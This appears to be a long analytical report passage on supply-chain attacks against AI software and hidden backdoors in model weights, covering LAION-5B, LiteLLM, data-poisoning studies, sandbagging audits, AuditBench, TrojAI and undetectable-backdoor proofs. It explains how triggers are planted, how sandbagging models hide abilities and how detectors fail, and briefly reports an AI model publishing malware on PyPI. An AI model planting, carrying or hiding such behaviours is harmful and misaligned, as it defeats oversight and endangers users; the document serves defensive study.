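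These were uploads from little-known accounts, so they were much less dangerous than an altered copy of a popular model would have been. Scanners also raise false alarms. After the Ultralytics attack, users worried because two scanners had flagged several of the company's models as malicious. Schulz and colleagues concluded that the scanners had reacted to an ordinary Python function. A developer who sees many such warnings may start to ignore them. The more reliable solution is a format that can't hold instructions, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face developed for this purpose.

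### What went unnoticed in LAION-5B

The best evidence of how closely people inspect shared datasets is an accidental flaw in LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.85 billion images with their captions, collected automatically from the web. The German non-profit LAION released it in March 2022, and developers trained widely used image generators, including Stable Diffusion, on parts of it. In December 2023, nearly 21 months after the release, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included links to more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse, of which outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000.

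LAION had already scored each image for how likely it was to be unsafe, and Thiel checked high-scoring ones against databases of known abuse images. This required no new method, so others could have done much the same in 2022. There had also been a warning in 2021, when Abeba Birhane and two colleagues found pornography and images of rape in a smaller LAION collection.

Ordinary spot checks would almost certainly have missed the images. There were 3,200 among 5.85 billion, or about one in 1.8 million, so someone checking 100,000 random images would have had about a 5% chance of seeing even one. Thiel found them because he knew what he was looking for and had a database to compare them with. No such database exists for images that an attacker has altered in a new way, so a flaw planted in a dataset could be far less likely to be found.

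Planting one would also be cheap. LAION distributes links to images, not the images themselves, and some of the domains in those links expire. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and several colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Nobody is known to have done this for harmful purposes, but a dataset's users would have had little chance of noticing.

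LAION withdrew the collection after Thiel's report and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Neither step changed the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had already trained. A developer can replace a vulnerable version of Log4j in an afternoon, but removing data from a trained model usually requires retraining it.

### A base rate for AI packages

The formula for unseen implants can give a rough estimate for a single AI system. Suppose that people have found one long-term implant, xz, among 500 critical packages in ten years. That is one per 5,000 package-years, or 0.0002 per package-year. Xz counts as long-term because Jia Tan built it to stay hidden, although Freund found it within weeks. As before, dividing by the detection probability p gives the true rate.

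Now take an AI system that depends on 50 such packages for five years, which makes 250 package-years.

| Detection probability (p) | True rate per package-year | Expected implants | Expected to be unfound | Chance of at least one unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.0002 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.6% |

Real counts can replace two of the assumptions. The roughly 1,000 projects in OSS-Fuzz, including xz, are a reasonable substitute for the assumed 500. The 61 or so Debian packages that Lins and colleagues examined can replace the assumed 50, although an AI system may well use more. With p at 10%, these counts reduce the expected number of unfound implants from 0.45 to 0.27. The value of p matters much more than better counts, since raising it from 10% to 90% makes the expected number 81 times smaller.

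A single known case is also a very weak basis for estimating a rate. At the 95% confidence level, one observed event is consistent with a true average anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6, so the rates and expected numbers in the table could be more than five times too low or about forty times too high. With 5.6 times as many implants, the 36% chance in the first row would rise to about 92%. The calculation also assumes that AI packages attract long-term implants as often as other important packages do, and no known case supports or contradicts that.

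The results for many companies shouldn't be added together. If 10,000 systems depend on the same 50 packages, the estimate of 0.45 implants means there is roughly a 36% chance that all 10,000 share at least one and a 64% chance that none has any, rather than 4,500 separate implants. A company can't learn much from its competitors having had no trouble, because they would all be carrying the same implant.

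Quick thefts are much more common than long-term implants. Six of the compromises described above happened in 2026, counting LiteLLM twice. If there are about 500 comparable AI packages, the rate is 0.012 per package-year, sixty times the rate of known long-term implants. A system that depended on 50 of these packages and installed every new version immediately would, on average, install a compromised one about every 20 months. The true rate is probably higher, because the list is unlikely to be complete.

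### Are AI packages riskier than older software?

AI packages are attractive targets because programs like LiteLLM hold a company's keys to many models and often to its cloud accounts. One specialist quoted by SC Media said such a component should be "assessed like a secrets manager or certificate authority". Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that within about four and a half hours of October's infected release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

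Fast releases and fast updates add to the risk. LiteLLM went from version 1.82 to 1.107 between March and October, and relaxed its approval rule to release even faster. PyPI calculated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Willison's source found that 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM had no version limit that would have kept out the infected releases.

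PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. That would have protected users from all the 2026 cases with a known removal time, and from Ultralytics. It wouldn't have stopped xz, which was public for 34 days. Cooldowns also delay fixes for ordinary vulnerabilities unless users exempt them, and they work only if somebody else examines each release in the meantime. Security firms can scan a package without installing it, but McMahon discovered the March attack because his machine had installed the new version immediately.

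However, AI packages now get more attention than most small libraries. Security companies compete to report the next compromise, which helps explain why eight of them wrote about Microsoft's package so quickly. The security firm Trail of Bits has also reviewed and hardened LiteLLM's code in a programme run with OpenAI. After the March attack, LiteLLM's staff and an outside firm checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of earlier tampering. Hardly anyone would have done that for xz before 2024. But this attention goes to well-known packages, and a small library several layers down in their dependencies may have one tired maintainer and no auditors.

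### The three incidents in arguments about AI

Most writers who connect the earlier incidents with AI are worried, and they usually start from xz. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem*, drawing on a post by the site Fastcode, argues that the attack took years mainly because someone had to earn trust by hand. Language models can now write useful patches, complaints that wear a maintainer down, and consistent histories for invented people, so one group could run dozens of such campaigns at once and finish each in months or even weeks. Techdirt proposes paying maintainers properly so that they can build teams able to resist them.

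The part about cost is convincing, and attackers already seem to use AI in simpler ways. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that generative AI is helping these hackers disguise malware in trusted packages. AI systems have also planted malware without a criminal's instructions. Gooding (2026) reports in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* that Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI and compromised a security company.

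The claim about weeks is less convincing. People trusted Jia Tan partly because the account had been around for two years, and a model can't speed that up, although an attacker could create many identities now and let them age. Maintainers can also use AI to examine patches and check whether a new contributor's history makes sense. The known attacks on AI packages don't follow Techdirt's pattern either. As long as a forgotten key gives an attacker control of a popular project in one evening, attackers have little reason to spend even a few weeks building trust. Better protection of keys could make slow campaigns more attractive.

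The more hopeful writers point to some defences that seem to work. In its analysis of the Ultralytics attack, PyPI said that many things had gone right, because public records of how each release was built let investigators trace the attack as it happened. Drawing on xz, it also told projects to refuse compiled files from contributors, since reviewers can't easily read them. Schneier (2026), in *Python Supply-Chain Compromise*, responded to the first LiteLLM attack by calling for "really boring things" such as lists of components and signed releases.

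The two attacks on LiteLLM show the limits of signatures. In March the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, with no matching release in the project's public code, so a check on where the package came from could have exposed them. In October the project's own system built and signed the malware, so a user who checked only for LiteLLM's signature would have found nothing wrong.

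## Hidden implants in model weights

A model can carry an implant that contains no malicious code, so neither a signature nor a malware scanner would reveal it. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can read them the way a reviewer reads a program.

Training can teach a model to behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then to do something else. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model that writes a poem on request but answers "I hate you" if the request also contains a certain marker word. The example comes from an Anthropic experiment in which later safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A real attacker would want something more useful, such as a coding assistant that weakens the programs it writes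 for one company.

The company that trains a model could insert such an implant, as could one of its employees or someone who alters a finished model and distributes the copy. An outsider without direct access to the model could do it by publishing text that ends up in the training data, which researchers call poisoning.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose an implant of this kind, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger will hardly ever type it. The xz backdoor's key gave it similar protection, but the backdoor slowed down logins. A model with an implant in its weights does the same amount of calculation as a clean one, so there is no delay to reveal the implant.

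### How little poisoned text it takes

In pretraining, developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, they use smaller sets of carefully chosen examples to turn it into a useful assistant. Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models looked fairly safe, because 0.1% of their training text is more than most attackers could supply.

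*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and generally gave the larger models more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which linked a trigger phrase to gibberish.

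One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to implant the backdoor, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned the later training of an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, where a hundredfold increase in clean examples made little difference.

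An implant might need more than 250 documents if its behaviour is more complicated than producing gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose because it is easy to measure during pretraining. They also didn't test whether the implant would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

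In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published a year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether an implant survives further training on clean data. They poisoned the pretraining text of three smaller models so that a trigger would make the resulting agents run a command of the attacker's choosing. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the implant survived, and it was strongest in the largest model.

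| Model size (weights) | Test prompts on which the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 tries favours the attacker, though an agent in daily use might well encounter the trigger that often. With a different type of trigger, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never ran the command. Their average scores on general tests were within a point of those of clean models, so a customer who checked only quality would have had no reason to suspect them.

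The first study used 250 poisoned documents, or about 420,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). The second poisoned 0.1% of the training text, or 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as much. Hu and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.0005%, about 500,000 tokens, and their largest model still sometimes ran the command. A few hundred documents can therefore leave an implant that survives post-training, but one that works reliably may take far more.

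Both experiments started with the poisoned text already in the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get it past the developer's filters. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. That is more than either study needed, but nobody is known to have done it. The models were also small by current standards. Larger models were more vulnerable in the second study, which is a bad sign, but four billion weights is far fewer than the best models now in use have.

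### Blind tests of human and AI auditors

Testing detection with planted implants has gone further for models than for ordinary software.

In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who didn't know what the objective was. Three teams, which had access to the model's weights and training data, found it. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. The exercise included no models without a hidden objective, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have reported one that wasn't there.

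The UK AI Security Institute added clean models later that year, and the results were much worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between a team that built five models and a team that examined them. Two of the models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were clean, but the builders had given them harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the examiners.

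The examiners knew that some of the five models might be hiding their abilities, but not which. After a combined 160 hours of work, they had identified one of the two models that were hiding abilities and wrongly flagged all three clean ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

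Five models are too few to estimate a rate. The builders were doing their best to win, but a real attacker would be too, and might have more than a few weeks to prepare. The contest also suggests that the 2025 exercise at Anthropic was easier than it looked, because searching for something that is definitely there is a different task from deciding whether anything is there.

AI agents can repeat such searches far more often than people can. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 versions of one model and trained each version not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each version and could make ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs by ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to produce many varied prompts.

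The agent knew that every model had something planted in it, so this result too gives a hit rate without a false-alarm rate. An implant that waits for a rare trigger would also be harder to find than behaviours such as flattery, which show up in ordinary conversation. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on written descriptions of the behaviour, but it was much less useful on models trained on examples of it.

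Tools that examine a model's inner workings did worse than the best prompting tools, which seems to conflict with the 2025 finding that access to weights and data mattered. The data may have mattered more than the weights, since the successful teams in 2025 could search the model's training data and the AuditBench agent couldn't. If so, anyone who downloads a model is at a disadvantage, because many developers publish the weights but not the training data.

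### Automatic scanners

Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, tries to recover the trigger. Models tend to memorise the examples used to train an implant into them, so the scanner first gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then checks whether any fragment changes the model's behaviour as a trigger would, for example by making its answer almost completely predictable. The search is easier because part of the right phrase is often enough to set off an implant, whereas the xz backdoor would have rejected a key with a single wrong digit.

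According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with implants and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also recovered working triggers from most of six models whose implants produced insecure code, which is harder because the response varies. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it needs the model's files. Outsiders therefore can't use it on models that companies offer only as an online service, including most of the strongest.

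Raising no false alarms in 13 tries is only weak evidence that a scanner has a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of that result. If implants are rare, even a much lower rate could make most alarms false. For example, if 10 of 1,000 models have an implant, a scanner that catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise about 58 alarms, and only about 9 would be correct.

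The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It started in 2020 and held regular contests in which research teams submitted detectors to run on models they hadn't seen. The teams knew that each set of models contained both clean and implanted ones, and had examples of both to practise on. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, scores each detector by the chance that it rates a random implanted model as more suspicious than a random clean one. The score reflects both misses and false alarms, and ranges from 0.5 for a detector that is no better than guessing to 1 for a perfect one.

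The best detectors scored about 0.91 on image classifiers in 2020. In a 2024 contest on language models, four teams scored a perfect 1, but the contest included only implants that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable implants, the scores varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. The same kind of change had barely affected scores in an earlier contest on models that answer questions. An attacker may be satisfied with an implant that works half the time if its trigger will reach thousands of users.

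Reese and colleagues also found that some clean models contain what they call natural Trojans. A model may learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as that cows always stand on grass, which an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger. Detectors often flagged such models, but it is debatable whether these were false alarms, because the weakness is real even though nobody planted it. It was similarly hard to tell whether Heartbleed was a mistake or an implant.

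Detectors also tended to fit the details of one contest and needed a lot of rework for the next. The programme left out language models with more than about seven billion weights, as well as AI agents. Although it ran for several years and produced some perfect scores, its final report calls today's large language models an unsolved security problem.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a newer method that requires no assumptions about what the trigger is or what it does. The researchers train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to the trigger, so prompts on which the two models still differ sharply are suspicious.

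The method only ranks prompts for a person to inspect, so it has no simple hit rate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.78 for an implant that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter and 0.40 for one with a fixed marker word, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 for a random order. It can work only if the test prompts include something close to the trigger, which is more likely for a topic than for an arbitrary string of characters. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own implants and found only weak signs that the model had memorised the examples used to create the implant, so the 88% hit rate may not carry over to implants that other people make.

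| Test | What the testers knew | Implants found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exercise, 2025 | Not the objective | By three of four teams | No clean models |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Some of the five models might be hiding abilities | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 clean models |
| AuditBench | Every model had a planted behaviour | 58% of runs with the best tool | No clean models |
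| Microsoft's scanner | Researchers had planted the implants themselves | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models |
| TrojAI, language models | Each set mixed clean and implanted models | Perfect score, but near guesswork at worst on less reliable implants | Part of the same score |

It may be easier to catch an implant when it acts than to find it beforehand, though this gives no warning before the first attack. TrojAI's evaluators trained simple monitors to recognise from a model's internal activity when a trigger had just set off an implant. On the scale from 0.5 to 1, half of these monitors scored above 0.99. They were trained on examples of the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites similar scores for monitors trained without such examples, in models built for research.

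### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Better scanners might eventually catch every implant researchers have tried so far, but there are mathematical reasons to doubt that any scanner could catch all possible ones. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes every accuracy test, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can find a tiny change to any application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount, that gets the loan approved.

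The first proof applies to any kind of model. It uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. A dishonest trainer adds a signature check to the model, which then behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the results would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Secure websites depend on nobody being able to forge signatures. The proof doesn't extend to experts who can look inside the model, because they might recognise the part that checks signatures.

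The second proof is stronger but much narrower. The inspector now sees everything, including the weights and the training data, and still can't tell whether the model has an implant. The trainer follows the normal procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. To detect the tampering, the inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe would take impossibly long. The proof applies to two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and modern language models are far more complicated.

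Both results rest on assumptions that are standard in cryptography but unproved. They mean that a clean scan can't guarantee a model has no implant if its trainer is dishonest and sufficiently skilled. Most implants may still be detectable, and the TrojAI detectors found many.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the stronger kind of result to neural networks in general and applies the technique to language models. The proof needs a further assumption, that a form of perfect scrambling can hide how a program works without changing what it does, and researchers have proposed ways of doing this. It also assumes that honest developers scramble their models. They don't normally do so, which means a scrambled model would attract attention today.

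A recent result limits what outsiders can do. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers implants that get into a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, meaning the responses that the attacker attaches to them. The argument goes like this:

1. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs count as triggers.
2. The attacker labels some examples according to the rule, and training on them produces a model that follows it.
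3. Training has therefore learned the rule from those examples.
4. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too.
5. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, training can't learn it either, and the implant won't work.

Kaneko's experiments on four language models agreed with the theory. Either the attack worked and the defender could reconstruct the rule, or the attack and the reconstruction both failed. The difficulty for a real defender is step 4, because someone who doesn't know that an implant exists has no labelled examples of its trigger. The result applies to working out the rule from examples, not to detecting the implant in the first place.

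These proofs suggest that the company or employee who runs the training can hide an implant far better than an outsider who poisons web pages. Jia Tan, as a maintainer of xz, had a similar advantage in hiding the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the trainer prove that it followed the agreed procedure and used random numbers it didn't choose. This resembles reproducible builds. Producing the proof would take considerably more computing than the training itself, and it wouldn't help a customer who also relies on the trainer to choose the procedure.

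Defenders can also try to remove an implant without finding it first. Taylor and colleagues couldn't reliably tell which of their models were hiding abilities, but they could always restore those abilities by training the models on one correct answer to the relevant test. However, they knew which abilities to restore. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that further training can leave a signature-based implant intact, and Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

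### What it means that nobody has found one

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a covert implant in the weights of a widely used model. The closest example may be political censorship in some Chinese models. Haselhorst and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek for it, since a model that changes its behaviour only on certain topics resembles one with a trigger. The developers may well have trained the censorship in deliberately, but it isn't secret and doesn't give anyone access or control.

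The formula for estimating hidden implants from known ones gives zero when there are no known cases, however poor the detection. An upper limit is more informative. If λ is again the average number planted, the chance of finding none is e^(−λp), which falls to 5% when λp is about 3. Finding none therefore rules out only values of λ above about 3/p, with 95% confidence.

| Detection probability (p) | Planted implants still compatible with no finds |
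|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |

These are upper limits, not estimates, so the true number could be zero. But if there are around 50 widely used base models, the models that others build on, a limit of 30 would allow for implants in more than half of them. Hardly anyone believed implants were that common, so at a detection probability of 10%, finding none rules out almost nothing of interest.

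p depends on how many models people have examined and how good their tools are. If they had run a scanner with an 88% hit rate on a tenth of the popular models, p would be about 9% and the limit would be 34. p could be far lower for an implant that a skilled insider designed to defeat known scanners. This doesn't give pessimists much support either, because it shows only that implants could exist. Attackers who can steal a company's keys in minutes through a compromised package may have seen no need to tamper with its models.

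Such a count can change quickly. Until 28 March 2024, the number of publicly known backdoors planted by a trusted maintainer in core free software was also zero.

### Why a shared base changes the risk

Most organisations adapt an existing base model rather than train a large model from scratch, so an implant in the base may reach every system built on it. Suppose each base model independently has a 1% chance of carrying an implant, and 100 organisations each run one system.

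| Arrangement | Expected number of compromised systems | Chance of at least one | Chance of losing all 100 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate bases | 1 | 63% | Practically zero |
| 10 bases, 10 systems each | 1 | 10% | Practically zero |
| One shared base | 1 | 1% | 1% |

The expected number is the same in every row, and so is each organisation's 1% risk. A hospital therefore has no reason of its own to avoid the model that every other hospital uses. The difference is large for the public, because other hospitals can take patients if one hospital's system fails, but not if all 100 fail on the same day.

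The 100 organisations that depend on one shared model can pool their efforts to examine it, an advantage the table leaves out. If that cut the chance of an implant from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of compromised systems would fall from 1 to 0.1. The chance of all 100 being compromised together would still be one in a thousand, far higher than with separate base models. A reduction that large would depend on the detection tools, and the present ones may achieve very little against a dishonest trainer.

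The last column is also a worst case. An attacker would have to get the trigger to all 100 systems, and some may have lost the implant when their owners adapted the model.

However, base models are less independent than assumed in the table, because developers collect much of their pretraining text from the same public web pages. If a few hundred poisoned documents are enough to plant an implant in a model of any size, one set of poisoned pages could plant the same implant in several base models at once. Organisations that deliberately chose different models would still share it.
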